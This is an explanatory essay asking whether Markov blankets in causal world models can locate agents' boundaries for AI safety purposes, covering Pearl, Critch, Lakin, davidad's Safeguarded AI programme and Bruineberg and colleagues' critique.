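# Can agent boundaries be read off causal structure in learned world models?

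## What is a Markov blanket, and why use one to look for agents?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens one part of a system off from the rest. If you know the values of the variables in the blanket, learning what lies outside it gives you no more information about what lies inside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 in work on programs that reason under uncertainty, where a blanket shows which variables a calculation can leave out. Later, the neuroscientist Karl Friston treated blankets as the edges of living things, and some AI safety researchers, including Andrew Critch, hope that an AI could use a version of them to find the agents around it and tell where each one ends.

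The AI would plan with a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop, often under different possible actions. The model may contain only variables and the influences among them, with nothing labeled "person". If those influences are sparser where agents end, the AI could find a person's boundary in the model's causal structure without anyone having to draw it by hand.

### Variables and the information they share

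A random variable is a quantity with several possible values and a probability for each. Capital letters stand for variables and small letters for their values, so P(x) is the probability that X takes the value x. P(x | y), read as "the probability of x given y", is the probability that X takes the value x when Y is known to have the value y. If P(x | y) = P(x) for all values x and y, then X and Y are independent, and knowing Y does not help predict X.

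Conditional independence brings in a third variable. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z)

for every combination of y and z that can occur. Somebody who knows Z gains nothing about X from also learning Y. The usual shorthand is X ⊥ Y | Z, and Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, describes Z as screening X off from Y. Each letter can also stand for a group of variables, since a group amounts to one compound variable.

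In practice dependence comes in degrees. The mutual information of two variables, I(X; Y), is the amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows Z:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) log [ P(x, y | z) / ( P(x | z) P(y | z) ) ]

The sum runs over all values of the three variables. The fraction is the probability that x and y occur together given z, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent given z. When the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The sum is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, so *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test whether a system has a blanket. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base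 2 and in nats if it is natural.

A toy bacterium illustrates the measure. Let N indicate whether the surrounding water contains a nutrient, with values 0 and 1 equally likely. A receptor R on the cell's surface copies N with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the opposite value. A signal S inside the cell copies R in the same way. S then equals N if both copies succeed or both fail, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observer has one bit of uncertainty about N before seeing S and about 0.68 bits afterwards, so N and S share about 0.32 bits of information.

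Now suppose the observer sees that the receptor R is 1. The signal S is then 1 with probability 0.9 whether or not nutrient is present, because the noise in the second copying step is independent of the nutrient. When R = 0, S is also independent of the nutrient. So I(N; S | R) = 0, which means that once the observer knows R, S gives no further information about the nutrient.

### Causal graphs and interventions

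Shared information has no direction. N and S share 0.32 bits, but that number does not show that the nutrient affects the signal and not the reverse. A causal graph adds the direction. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so the bacterium's graph is N → R → S. N is called a parent of R, and S is a child of R. The standard theory deals with graphs in which no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. An animal and its surroundings affect each other, which would create such a loop. A common solution is to give each variable a separate copy at each moment, so that arrows run only from earlier to later.

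In Pearl's example of a causal graph, the season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who switches it on can infer neither from the fact that it is running. The pavement gets wet in both cases. Switching the sprinkler on is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, and Pearl writes it as do(X = x). He works out its effects by deleting the arrows that point into the variable, fixing its value, and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

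In the bacterium, observing R = 1 raises the probability of nutrient from 0.5 to 0.9. If a chemist instead forces the receptor on, written do(R = 1), that probability stays at 0.5. In both cases, S is 1 with probability 0.9.

This procedure assumes what Pearl calls autonomy, which means that each variable responds to its parents through its own mechanism, and that one can change this mechanism without disturbing the others. Even a complete table of probabilities does not contain that assumption, so it cannot predict what an intervention will do, whereas a causal model can. Anything that chooses among actions needs these predictions, because its actions are interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* notes that a causal model also has implications for counterfactual claims, which are claims about what would have happened had things gone differently.

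### The blanket and the rule for finding it

*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) defines the Markov blanket by independence alone. A blanket of X is a set B of other variables such that, given B, X is independent of all the remaining variables. The paper also gives a rule for reading a blanket off a graph, which is to take the parents of X, the children of X, and the other parents of those children. In the bacterium example, the blanket of S is just R, and the blanket of R is N and S. In the pavement example, the blanket of rain is the season, the wet pavement and the sprinkler. Slipperiness is excluded because it gives no further information about rain once we know that the pavement is wet.

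The sprinkler neither causes rain nor results from it, but it is on that list because the two share an effect. Independent causes become informative about each other once their common effect is known. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, give the textbook example of a burglar alarm that goes off when it detects movement, and sometimes when there is a surge in the electricity supply. Suppose that movement and surges each occur on one night in ten, independently, and that either one is sure to trigger the alarm. The alarm then sounds on 19 nights in a hundred, and on such a night the probability that something moved is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If the householder also learns that there was a surge, the probability of movement drops back to 0.1. If she learns that there was none, it rises to 1. The mutual information between movement and surges is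 zero when nothing is known about the alarm, and about 0.14 bits, averaged over all nights, given whether the alarm sounded.

AI researchers call this explaining away. Pearl also describes a graduate school that admits people for high grades or for musical talent. Among its students, the two go together less often than they would by chance, even if they are unrelated in the general population. A Markov blanket that includes a node's child must therefore also include the child's other parents, because knowing the child's value makes the node dependent on them.

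In the network of Bruineberg and colleagues, a burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause movement, and movement or a power surge can set off an alarm. John, a neighbour, has promised to call if he hears the alarm, but his tinnitus sometimes makes him call when it is silent. The Markov blanket of movement is the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and his tinnitus. Once we know those two, knowing whether there was a burglar doesn't help us predict whether John will call.

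The rule works for groups of variables as well, and in that form it divides a system into three parts: an interior, a boundary around it (the blanket), and an environment made up of everything else. Critch's word for the interior is "viscera", and Friston's term is "internal states". The three parts satisfy

P(interior, environment | boundary) = P(interior | boundary) × P(environment | boundary).

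Where the blanket falls depends on what one first puts in the interior. If the interior is the whole body of a woman pushing a door, the door is a child of something inside it. If the wind pushes the same door, it is another parent of that child, so the technical definition includes the wind in her blanket, even though it is well outside her skin.

Blankets are also not unique. Any set that contains a blanket is a blanket too, so R and N together screen S off from the rest just as R does alone. A blanket from which nothing can be removed is called a Markov boundary, though usage varies, and surveys such as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, define the blanket itself as minimal. The set that the graph rule returns need not be minimal, as Pearl and colleagues warn. According to *Efficient Bayesian network structure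 learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021), a variable has exactly one Markov boundary if every combination of values has positive probability. Otherwise it can have several. Suppose the bacterium has a marker R′ that always takes the same value as R but has no effect on anything. Then {R} and {R′} are both Markov boundaries of S, and the probabilities alone do not show which one is the receptor. An intervention does show this, because forcing R to a new value changes S and forcing R′ does not.

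### Why blankets look like the edges of agents

A cell interacts with its surroundings through its membrane. Light affects the brain through the retina, and the brain affects what the eye sees next through the muscles that turn it. Aguilera and colleagues cite both as the usual examples of this kind of boundary, but their paper goes on to question how often the independence really holds. The part of the boundary that carries influence inward is the passive boundary (Friston's "sensory states"), and the part that carries influence outward is the active boundary. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a blog post that distils Critch's account, models a human and an environment as two chains, each influencing its own next state, with a boundary between them.

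Another advantage of the test is that it needs no list of what counts as an agent. Philosophers who dispute whether a notebook or a telephone can be part of someone's mind have often accused one another of assuming the answer in their definition of the mental. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* offers Markov blankets as a precise criterion that avoids this. However, the boundaries it gives are nested, with smaller ones inside larger ones, and sometimes include objects in a person's environment, so an AI looking for a single boundary to respect would find several.

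Engineers are interested for a similar reason. To model a complicated system, they usually draw a boundary around some of its parts themselves, then study what goes in and out. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for the boundary, given only observations of the small parts. It correctly labelled the components of a burning fuse, a simulated cell, and Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls).

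### What a blanket leaves open

A fuse has a Markov blanket, as a cell does, even though it isn't an agent. Every variable in a graph has a blanket, and so does every group of variables. The alarm network has eight variables, so there are 254 ways to select some but not all of them, and each selection has a blanket. The burglar's blanket contains one child (movement) and one other parent of that child (the cat). The power surge's blanket also contains one child (the alarm) and one other parent (movement). The two blankets have the same form, but only the burglar is an agent. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates that one can divide the system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else".

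A thin Markov blanket is not enough to identify an agent, though it does reveal something about the system. Where influences are dense, most groups of variables have blankets that include nearly everything else, so a thin blanket with a great deal on either side is unusual. But a cup can be described this way too. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, models a cup's surface as a Markov blanket, with the wall, rim and handle standing between the interior and the hand or air outside. He found Beck and Ramstead's algorithm insufficient for product design because it returns whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what that blanket is for, so he added requirements for what the object must do. In his simulations, those requirements largely determined the kind of surface produced when the data were weak.

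Using Markov blankets to find agents conflates three tasks: finding a separation, finding an agent, and finding what deserves protection. The first is statistical, and conditional mutual information measures how good the separation is. Finding an agent also requires showing that whatever is inside the blanket perceives, chooses and acts. The cup fails this test, although its wall is an excellent separation. Finding what deserves protection is a moral task, and agency does not settle it. A bacterium that senses nutrients and swims towards them is an agent in at least a thin sense, but a doctor has good reason to destroy its boundary with an antibiotic. A patient under anaesthetic senses and does almost nothing, and her surgeon still owes her every care. In the alarm network, the burglar has a blanket of two variables, but the householder whom the alarm is meant to protect is not in the graph.

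## What would an AI be asked to find and respect?

Andrew Critch's definition of a living system starts from a Markov blanket and adds that something inside the blanket must be making decisions that keep the blanket in place. He set it out in a blog post, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, the fence around a yard and a national border. A living system, on this definition, meets four conditions:

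1. It is part of the world.
2. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, causally, from the rest of the world.
3. The boundary has passive features, which carry influence inward, and active features, which carry influence outward.
4. The interior and the boundary together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all four conditions.

Critch wants AI systems to respect humanity's efforts to keep itself in existence. He thinks the preference for keeping a boundary intact is unusual because different observers can check whether it has been satisfied. He avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic even when it makes sense to say they have preferences.

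### Dividing the world into four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, which is a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. Each state describes the entire world in full detail, including the living system. A transition function gives the probability of every possible next state. The model ignores relativity and quantum mechanics, but Critch doesn't think this makes the concept of a boundary less useful.

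He then splits each state into the interior V (for "viscera"), the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The interior mainly controls the features in A, and the environment mainly controls those in P. For a person, A might include the position of her hands, and P the light landing on her retinas. Together, the four parts must include everything in the state exactly once, but they don't have to be separate regions of space. Some features are hard to assign. When two people shake hands, each partly controls where both hands are.

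If primes mark the next time step, the influences that Critch allows are

(V, A, P) → (V′, A′)

(A, P, E) → (P′, E′)

The first line leaves out E, so the environment has no direct effect on the interior or the active boundary. The second leaves out V, so the interior has no direct effect on the passive boundary or the environment. Influence therefore takes at least two steps to pass between the interior and the environment.

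### Measuring what gets past the boundary

Critch expects real boundaries to leak, so he measures the leaks with conditional mutual information:

Infiltration = Agg I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

"Agg" combines the values for all time steps into one number, such as their average or maximum. An average over a long life can hide a single catastrophic moment that a maximum would show.

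Infiltration is the information that the present environment gives about the next state of the interior and active boundary, once the present interior and entire present boundary are known. Exfiltration is the information that the present interior gives about the next state of the passive boundary and environment, once the present boundary and environment are known. If both are zero, all influence between inside and outside passes through the boundary, entering through the passive part and leaving through the active part. Critch calls a boundary with low values an "approximate directed Markov blanket", where "directed" refers to these separate routes in and out. The ordinary Markov blanket condition relates the interior and environment at the same moment, whereas these measures relate one side now to the other side a step later.

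Conditioning on the variables after the vertical bar removes coincidental correlations. Suppose a woman saw rain this morning and is now carrying an umbrella through wet streets. The wet streets help predict that she will still be holding the umbrella a second from now, but they don't make her hold it. Once we know V and A, which include her memory of the rain and the grip of her hand, the streets add nothing to the prediction. Because each state describes the whole world, no hidden common cause is possible, so any information that remains must come from direct influence.

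Suppose the toy bacterium's receptor is on half the time, at random, and the signal inside the cell copies the receptor one step later. Half the time, also at random, the water contains a poison that the receptor cannot detect. If the membrane keeps the poison out, infiltration is zero. If the poison seeps through, it switches the signal off. When the receptor is on, the next signal then depends entirely on whether there is poison, so the environment supplies one bit of information. When the receptor is off, the signal will be off in any case, so the environment supplies none. Infiltration is therefore 0.5 bits per step. If the water contains poison only one time in a hundred, the same leak gives an infiltration of about 0.04 bits, so the result depends on which histories one averages over. A microscope that recorded the signal without disturbing the cell would raise exfiltration and leave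 infiltration unchanged.

The length of a time step also affects the result, although Critch does not consider it crucial. If each step lasts a minute, a shout can reach someone's ear and startle her within one step. The shouter is part of E at the start of the step, and her alarm is part of V at the end, but P at the start contains no trace of the sound. The shout then counts as infiltration, even though it reached her through the ear like any other sound.

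### Decisions that keep the boundary intact

The fourth condition requires the system to make decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as a function r that takes the present V, A and P and returns probabilities for V′ and A′. The environment is not among its inputs. He calls the gap between the rule's predictions and the true probabilities the description error, and assumes that it is zero only when the two match exactly. An exact match means that

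P(v′, a′ | v, a, p, e) = r(v′, a′ | v, a, p)

for every state e of the environment. Since e does not appear on the right, the left side cannot depend on it either. That is the definition of conditional independence, so infiltration must be zero. No decision rule can describe the poisoned bacterium perfectly. When the receptor is on, the next signal is certain to be off if there is poison and certain to be on if there is none, but the rule has to give the same probability in both cases. The best it can do is one half.

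One of Critch's two example measures of the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise of someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. For the bacterium, the best rule has an error of one bit when the receptor is on and zero when it is off, so its average error is 0.5 bits, the same as the infiltration. With this measure, the average error of the best possible rule at any step always equals the infiltration at that step.

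A low error shows that the rule predicts what the system does, but Critch stresses that the system may still decide badly. The rule might describe an organism that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and picks the best option it can find, but he thinks it is more realistic to describe organisms as satisficers, which settle for an option that is good enough.

The rule must also keep predicting the system over time. A moth that flies into a candle may follow its decision rule perfectly until it burns, but after that the rule no longer predicts it, and the error over the whole period rises. If a rule fits well over a long period, the boundary must have stayed mostly intact, and the system's own choices cannot have done much to destroy it. Critch also defines a "situation rule", which predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E. It works well when exfiltration is low and the environment remains hospitable,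 and he suggests this could define what it means for a living system to have a niche.

Friston divides the world in almost the same way, as Critch acknowledges. But Critch finds it hard to tell from Friston's writings what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, so he rebuilt the idea from Pearl's causal graphs. He also rejects part of the free energy principle, Friston's theory that anything that persists behind a Markov blanket can be described as if it inferred the causes of its sensory states. In that theory, organisms act to minimize free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. Critch objects that many organisms satisfice instead of minimizing anything, and that they survive because they keep functioning as decision-makers, not because they avoid surprise. He adds that organisms can bargain to save energy for other goals. This last objection is the weakest, because Friston's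 free energy has nothing directly to do with the energy in food.

### Crossing a boundary without violating it

Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex does this without disrupting Bailey's decision rule, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it.

Respecting a boundary is therefore different from keeping infiltration low. Bailey's interior changes depending on Alex's DNA, which was in Bailey's environment a moment earlier. This is infiltration unless the open pore counts as part of the passive boundary, and an AI that measured only infiltration would treat the exchange as an injury. To respect Bailey in Critch's sense, the AI would need to know Bailey's decision rule as well as where Bailey ends. Likewise, surgery changes a patient's interior but respects the patient's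 boundary if the patient has agreed to it.

Critch also conjectures that very different parties would converge on respect for boundaries as a norm. He labels this speculation, though he thinks "there's a theorem here". He expects standard protocols for respecting boundaries to emerge in colonies of almost any kind of living system. He reasons that mutual information and causation mean the same thing to everyone, so parties can agree more easily on preferences stated in those terms than on idiosyncratic ones. He cites a human example, the Belmont Report, which is the American statement of research ethics under which scientists must respect the autonomy of the people they experiment on.

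A shared definition would help parties who already want to leave each other alone, but it wouldn't give other parties a reason to want this. A fox and a rabbit could agree exactly on where the rabbit's boundary lies, and the fox would still want to bite through it. Critch would need to show that both sides of an encounter usually gain from restraint, even when one is far more powerful.

### Lakin's simpler version

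Chris Lakin, who has collected and distilled much of the writing on this idea, leaves out the decision rule in *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. Murder would violate a person's physical boundary, and mind control would violate her informational boundary. Exfiltration matters less in this version, though Lakin connects it with privacy, since a mind-reader would extract information that a person had not chosen to express.

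Lakin accepts that real blankets leak. Airborne viruses can affect people in ways they cannot prevent, and the brain's electrical activity slightly changes the fields around the head. But people try to reduce the leakage, and he takes this as evidence that the boundary matters to them. In a later post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he treats low infiltration as a sign that nothing has pierced the boundary, and asks which harms might involve no piercing.

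Lakin's version is easier to apply, since an AI would not have to work out how each person makes decisions. But it cannot distinguish Alex's exchange with Bailey from an attack. It also depends more heavily on finding the blanket correctly, because it relies on nothing else.

Lakin suggests finding the blankets with causal discovery, a family of methods that infer a causal graph from data. The AI would apply it to the world, look for the blankets of the beings it should respect, and watch for infiltration. His evidence that this could work is slight. He recalls asking a member of the Causal Incentives group, which has worked on discovering agents in causal models, whether the method could find agents in the real world, and getting the impression that the answer was "yeah possibly".

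### Boundaries as a safety specification

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by davidad, wanted to use boundaries in a specification that a computer could check. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) describes his design, in which people and AI systems would build a world model from scientific data and write down what stakeholders want to happen or to avoid. An AI would then search for a plan. No one would carry out the plan until a checking program had proved, within the model, that it was very likely to meet those requirements. The model would contain a set of probability distributions, and the proof would have to hold for the worst of them.

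The design assumes that people can build an understandable and sufficiently accurate world model, that the proofs are feasible, and that people can train AI systems that work within time limits. Davidad thinks that if any of these assumptions is false, people will notice before deployment, and the project will fail without causing a catastrophe.

Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis concerns the requirements themselves. He defines features as numbers, each zero or less, that are computed from a trajectory, meaning one possible course of events over a finite time. Under the hypothesis, there are features people can understand such that, if all of them stay near zero, humanity is very likely to avoid an existential catastrophe, and keeping them near zero is feasible with technology within scientific reach.

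If this is right, developers could make an AI safe without first giving it a complete account of human values. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), Kolly and Segerie report that Davidad compares this to protecting your hearing. You don't need to understand music to know that your ears are safe below 80 decibels. Davidad hopes to find a similarly simple property that rules out killing everyone and requires only what people would endorse if they knew more and had thought longer. Boundaries are his leading candidate. One feature might be the negative of the infiltration into a particular person.

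Such a property would leave many problems unsolved. According to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, which davidad proofread, a system built this way could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because a tumour grows inside the person's Markov blanket and treating it would mean crossing that boundary. Language models would help stakeholders express most of their requirements as violations of Markov blankets. Other models would look for situations that satisfy every requirement but still make people unhappy.

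Davidad has also described a "night-watchman" AI that would guarantee its citizens a basic level of security and do nothing else. Lakin's *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* quotes the utility function Davidad proposed for it in 2022. Each citizen gets a score that falls below zero if someone violates her boundary or if she lacks basic access to natural resources, and the overall score is the lowest of these. If one person's score is −5, the overall score is −5 even if everyone else is unharmed, so the AI cannot make up for harming her by benefiting others. But while she remains at −5, the AI gains nothing by preventing harm to a second person unless that harm would push the second person's score below −5. Lakin himself disagrees with telling an AI to minimize violations.

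A commenter on Lakin's *Safety First* doubted that safety needs a separate, compact definition, since language models have already absorbed a huge amount of writing about what people want. The commenter argued that if developers had enough control over an AI to stop it killing everyone, they could also tell it to check with them before doing anything its language model predicts people would dislike. This is a good reply to the claim that human values are too complicated to describe to a machine, but it has less force against davidad's design, where the requirements must be precise enough to appear in a proof. Kolly and Segerie worry that the system might have to rely on these requirements for decades, whereas davidad was confident of finding ones that would keep people safe for a few weeks.

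The proof also covers only what the model contains. If someone's boundary is in the wrong place in the world model, a plan that harms her may pass the check. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written dialogue with Lakin, davidad agreed that the task is to locate the important boundaries and then protect them, and that Markov blankets are a natural way to locate them. Clean air and water would need separate requirements. He mainly expected people to help list the objects in the world model, with boundaries either built into the modelling language or added afterwards as an interpretation of a neutral causal model. This approach relies much less on causal discovery than Lakin's suggestion does, since people would help identify one another. Davidad also considered the single global clock in Critch's definition "clearly inadequate", and preferred to record only which events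 can influence which others.

### What became of the programme

Davidad took his plan to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, as director of a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. In March 2024 he added a note to his original post saying that the programme's thesis had made most of the post out of date, although he still considered the new design an open agency architecture. The programme set out to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposed actions.

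Much of this changed within two years. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained why the agency had cancelled a planned strand of machine-learning research. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have the abilities the strand was meant to develop. ARIA later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned towards cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Davidad became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

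Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* thesis (May 2026) says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Her list of possible applications ranges from cryptographic software to vaccine supply chains, and none requires an AI to find a person's boundary. However, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists active research on languages for describing world models and for stating safety requirements. One project uses event structures, which record which events must come before others without needing a global clock.

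Someone could probably express a limit on infiltration in such a language, but they would first have to decide which variables make up a person's interior, her boundary and her environment. The programme's planned applications will not settle that. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement. Neither reason counts against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because neither shows whether a few features of a trajectory are enough to keep people safe.

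## Is a blanket a feature of a model or of the world?

Lakin would have an AI look for the Markov blankets around people, which assumes that the blankets are there to be found. Bruineberg and colleagues think this assumption needs an argument that nobody has yet given. They compare a Markov blanket to a contour line, which belongs to a map, and complain that writers on the free energy principle now treat it like a mountain or a river. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with a response and 35 commentaries, some by people whose work they had criticised.

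### From a shortcut in calculation to the edge of a living thing

Pearl's blankets reduce the computation needed to infer hidden causes from observations. A program can rarely compute the exact probabilities of those causes, because it would have to add up too many combinations of values. Variational inference replaces the sum with a search, which starts with a simple guess about the hidden variables and improves it until it is as close to the true probabilities as a guess of that kind can be. In one common version, the program improves the guess for one group of variables at a time, using only that group's blanket. To estimate whether John will call, it uses the alarm and his tinnitus and ignores the burglar. A person can use this method without believing that John's call has a physical boundary.

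Friston's theory treats animals as if they did something similar, inferring the state of the world from their receptors. Neuroscientists who work with the theory therefore build models of animals that supposedly have models of their own. One team used eye tracking and magnetic recordings of the brain to infer which model people might use as they look around. A blanket can appear in the scientists' model or in the one they attribute to the brain. In both cases it shows which variables matter for estimating which others, and Bruineberg and colleagues do not object to this use.

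They date the change to 2012 and 2013, and above all to Friston's paper "Life as we know it". In it he simulated a "primordial soup" of particles moving through a thick fluid. The particles pushed and pulled one another at short range, and most of them also affected their neighbours electrochemically. Friston prevented a third of them from doing so. Once the particles had formed a blob, he looked for a boundary in four steps:

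1. He drew an arrow from one particle to another wherever the first affected the second electrochemically.
2. He chose the eight most densely connected particles as the interior.
3. He found their blanket with Pearl's rule, by taking their parents, their children and their children's other parents.
4. He assigned the particles in the blanket that had parents in the environment to the passive boundary, and the rest to the active boundary.

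The boundary particles surrounded the interior, much as a membrane surrounds a cell. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising because the particles were closely packed and the forces were short-range, so whatever directly affected the middle had to be near it. They also point out that identifying the boundary involved many choices. Friston could have picked more or fewer than eight particles, set a different threshold for drawing an arrow, or included the mechanical forces he left out of the graph.

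Later papers often moved from the simulation to living things without acknowledging the change. In 2018, Allen and Friston wrote that the boundary of a system "can be described as a Markov blanket", which could be read as a claim about useful descriptions. On the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket", which makes the blanket something an organism has and can lose. Other writers claim that blankets "induce" independence between inside and outside. That makes little sense in Pearl's usage, where the independence defines the blanket.

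Bruineberg and colleagues therefore give the two uses separate names. A Pearl blanket is a Markov blanket that a scientist or an organism uses as a tool for drawing inferences with a model. A Friston blanket is a Markov blanket taken to be a real boundary between a system and its surroundings. They call research that uses Pearl blankets "inference with a model" and research that relies on Friston blankets "inference within a model". Pearl blankets are supported by decades of successful use in statistics, and Bruineberg and colleagues object to treating that success as support for Friston blankets.

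### The doctor's hammer

Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also decide to kick, or someone else can kick the leg and move it by force. The causal graph has seven variables:

doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons → leg movement

patient's intention → motor command → spinal neurons

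someone else's kick → leg movement

Suppose the interior is the motor command that the patient's brain sends to the spinal cord. The command's parent is the patient's intention, and its child is the firing of the spinal neurons. The doctor's hammer is the other parent of that firing, so it is part of the patient's boundary. Friston's fourth step would put the hammer in the passive boundary, alongside whatever the patient senses with, because the hammer's parent, the doctor's intention, lies in the environment.

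Taking the spinal neurons as the interior doesn't help. Their blanket consists of the hammer, the motor command, the leg movement and the other person's kick. This puts the patient's own intention in the environment, along with the doctor's, and makes the other person's kick part of the patient's active boundary. If the interior instead includes everything that belongs to the patient (the intention, the command, the spinal neurons and the moving leg), the blanket is the hammer and the kick, so the patient's boundary contains no part of the patient.

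The hammer has to stay in the blanket because of explaining away: if the spinal neurons have fired, learning that the hammer fell makes a motor command less likely. Without the hammer, the remaining variables no longer screen off the motor command from the doctor's intention, so they are not a Markov blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that one must either accept a strange boundary or give up the idea that conditional independence is the right way to draw it.

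A defender can reply that the graph is too crude. The hammer does not touch the spinal cord. It hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a nerve. If the modeller adds the stretch and the nerve signal, the signal replaces the hammer in the blanket of the motor command, and the hammer moves out into the environment, where common sense would put it. Other changes to the list of variables move the blanket too:

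| Change to the original graph | Blanket of the motor command |
|---|---|
| None | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
| Add the muscle's stretch and the nerve signal | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, nerve signal |
| Drop the hammer | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, doctor's intention |
| Drop the spinal neurons | Patient's intention, leg movement, hammer, kick |
| Merge the patient's intention with the command | Spinal neurons, hammer |
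| Merge the hammer and the kick into "outside force" | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, outside force |

Dropping a variable can also enlarge a blanket. In the alarm network, a second neighbour, Gloria, has promised to call if she hears the alarm. If a modeller leaves out the alarm, and the alarm is not perfectly reliable, the blanket of John's call grows from two variables to four: his tinnitus, the movement, the power surge and Gloria's call. Gloria's call has no effect on John's, but it becomes informative about his because the model no longer contains the alarm they both listen for.

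None of these changes alters the patient, the doctor or the neighbours. If the arrows are right, each blanket correctly describes a separation that holds among the variables in its model. But the world contains a great many such separations, and the choice of variables determines which ones a modeller will see.

Scientists often choose variables by comparing several models and keeping the one that best balances accuracy against simplicity. But that balance depends on the data and the question. Data from a brain scanner that averages over small blocks of tissue cannot support a model of single neurons, and someone who wants to know whether a burglar is in the house doesn't need to model the alarm's wiring. Bruineberg and colleagues allow that graphs built to guide interventions are different, since they are meant to show how the parts of a system affect one another, not just to predict its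 behavior with a simple model. Even so, such a graph is still a representation of the system at a scale that somebody chose.

There is no obvious point at which to stop adding detail either. The philosopher Michael Anderson, whom they quote, observed that there is always a cause closer to the brain than the last one named, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. This problem seems less serious for the hammer, which stays outside whether the boundary runs through the nerve or the synapse, than for the leg. In a detailed model that starts from the motor command, the blanket lies within the nervous system and the leg is part of the environment. An AI that guarded only this boundary could amputate the leg and register no infiltration, provided that the effects reached the brain through the nerves. To prevent this, the modeller has to start with a larger interior, and so must already know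 that the leg belongs to the patient.

In their response to the commentaries, Bruineberg and colleagues accept that a different set-up of the reflex, proposed by the commentator Spiegel, is more correct. They maintain that the scientist still chooses the interior, depending on what the scientist wants to know.

### What would connect the model to the world?

Someone could infer a boundary in the world from a blanket in a model by taking the mathematics literally. On this view, reality is a network of systems with blankets nested inside blankets, so Pearl's rule finds real boundaries. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "blanket-oriented ontology". They don't claim to refute it, but it is a premise about what reality is made of, and no calculation with blankets could establish it.

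A realist makes the more modest claim that blankets represent real edges, as a line on a map can represent a river. But the patient in the knee-jerk example has a different blanket in each model, so the realist needs a reason to prefer one model. If the reason is that this model puts the patient's edge in the right place, the modeller knew where the edge was before finding the blanket.

Some realists look for the reason in the free energy principle. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has suggested that the blankets that matter are those around the systems that minimize the most free energy. But others have described the Earth's climate and enzyme action in the same terms, and Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg did so for the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine's speed. If a governor passes the test, the test cannot pick out minds or living things.

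An instrumentalist says only that it is useful to describe organisms as if they had blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues find this position less problematic but also less interesting. Matteo Colombo replied in *Nothing but a useful tool?* that instrumentalists still have to show that the description is useful. A useful tool should lead to new predictions or help scientists intervene, and he thinks it is unclear whether models based on the free energy principle have done either.

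Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that a scientific realist who takes claims about Friston blankets literally needs further metaphysical premises to justify them. The mathematics does not supply these premises, and Bruineberg and colleagues add that its success elsewhere is no substitute for them. They suspect that the premises, once stated, would account for everything interesting in the argument. Their conclusion leaves open whether someone could defend such premises, and it does not imply that organisms have no boundaries.

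Marco Facchin made a sharper objection in *There is no "inference within a model"*. We have to pick out a system before we can compute its blanket with Pearl's rule, so we cannot use the blanket to discover the system. Facchin thinks that even an instrumentalist who wanted to use blankets as a guide to real edges would need two further rules of thumb: one to identify the models that capture the structure of the world rather than merely summarise data, and one to identify the separations in those models that correspond to real boundaries. Lakin's AI would need both rules. Facchin adds that such rules would be valuable in their own right.

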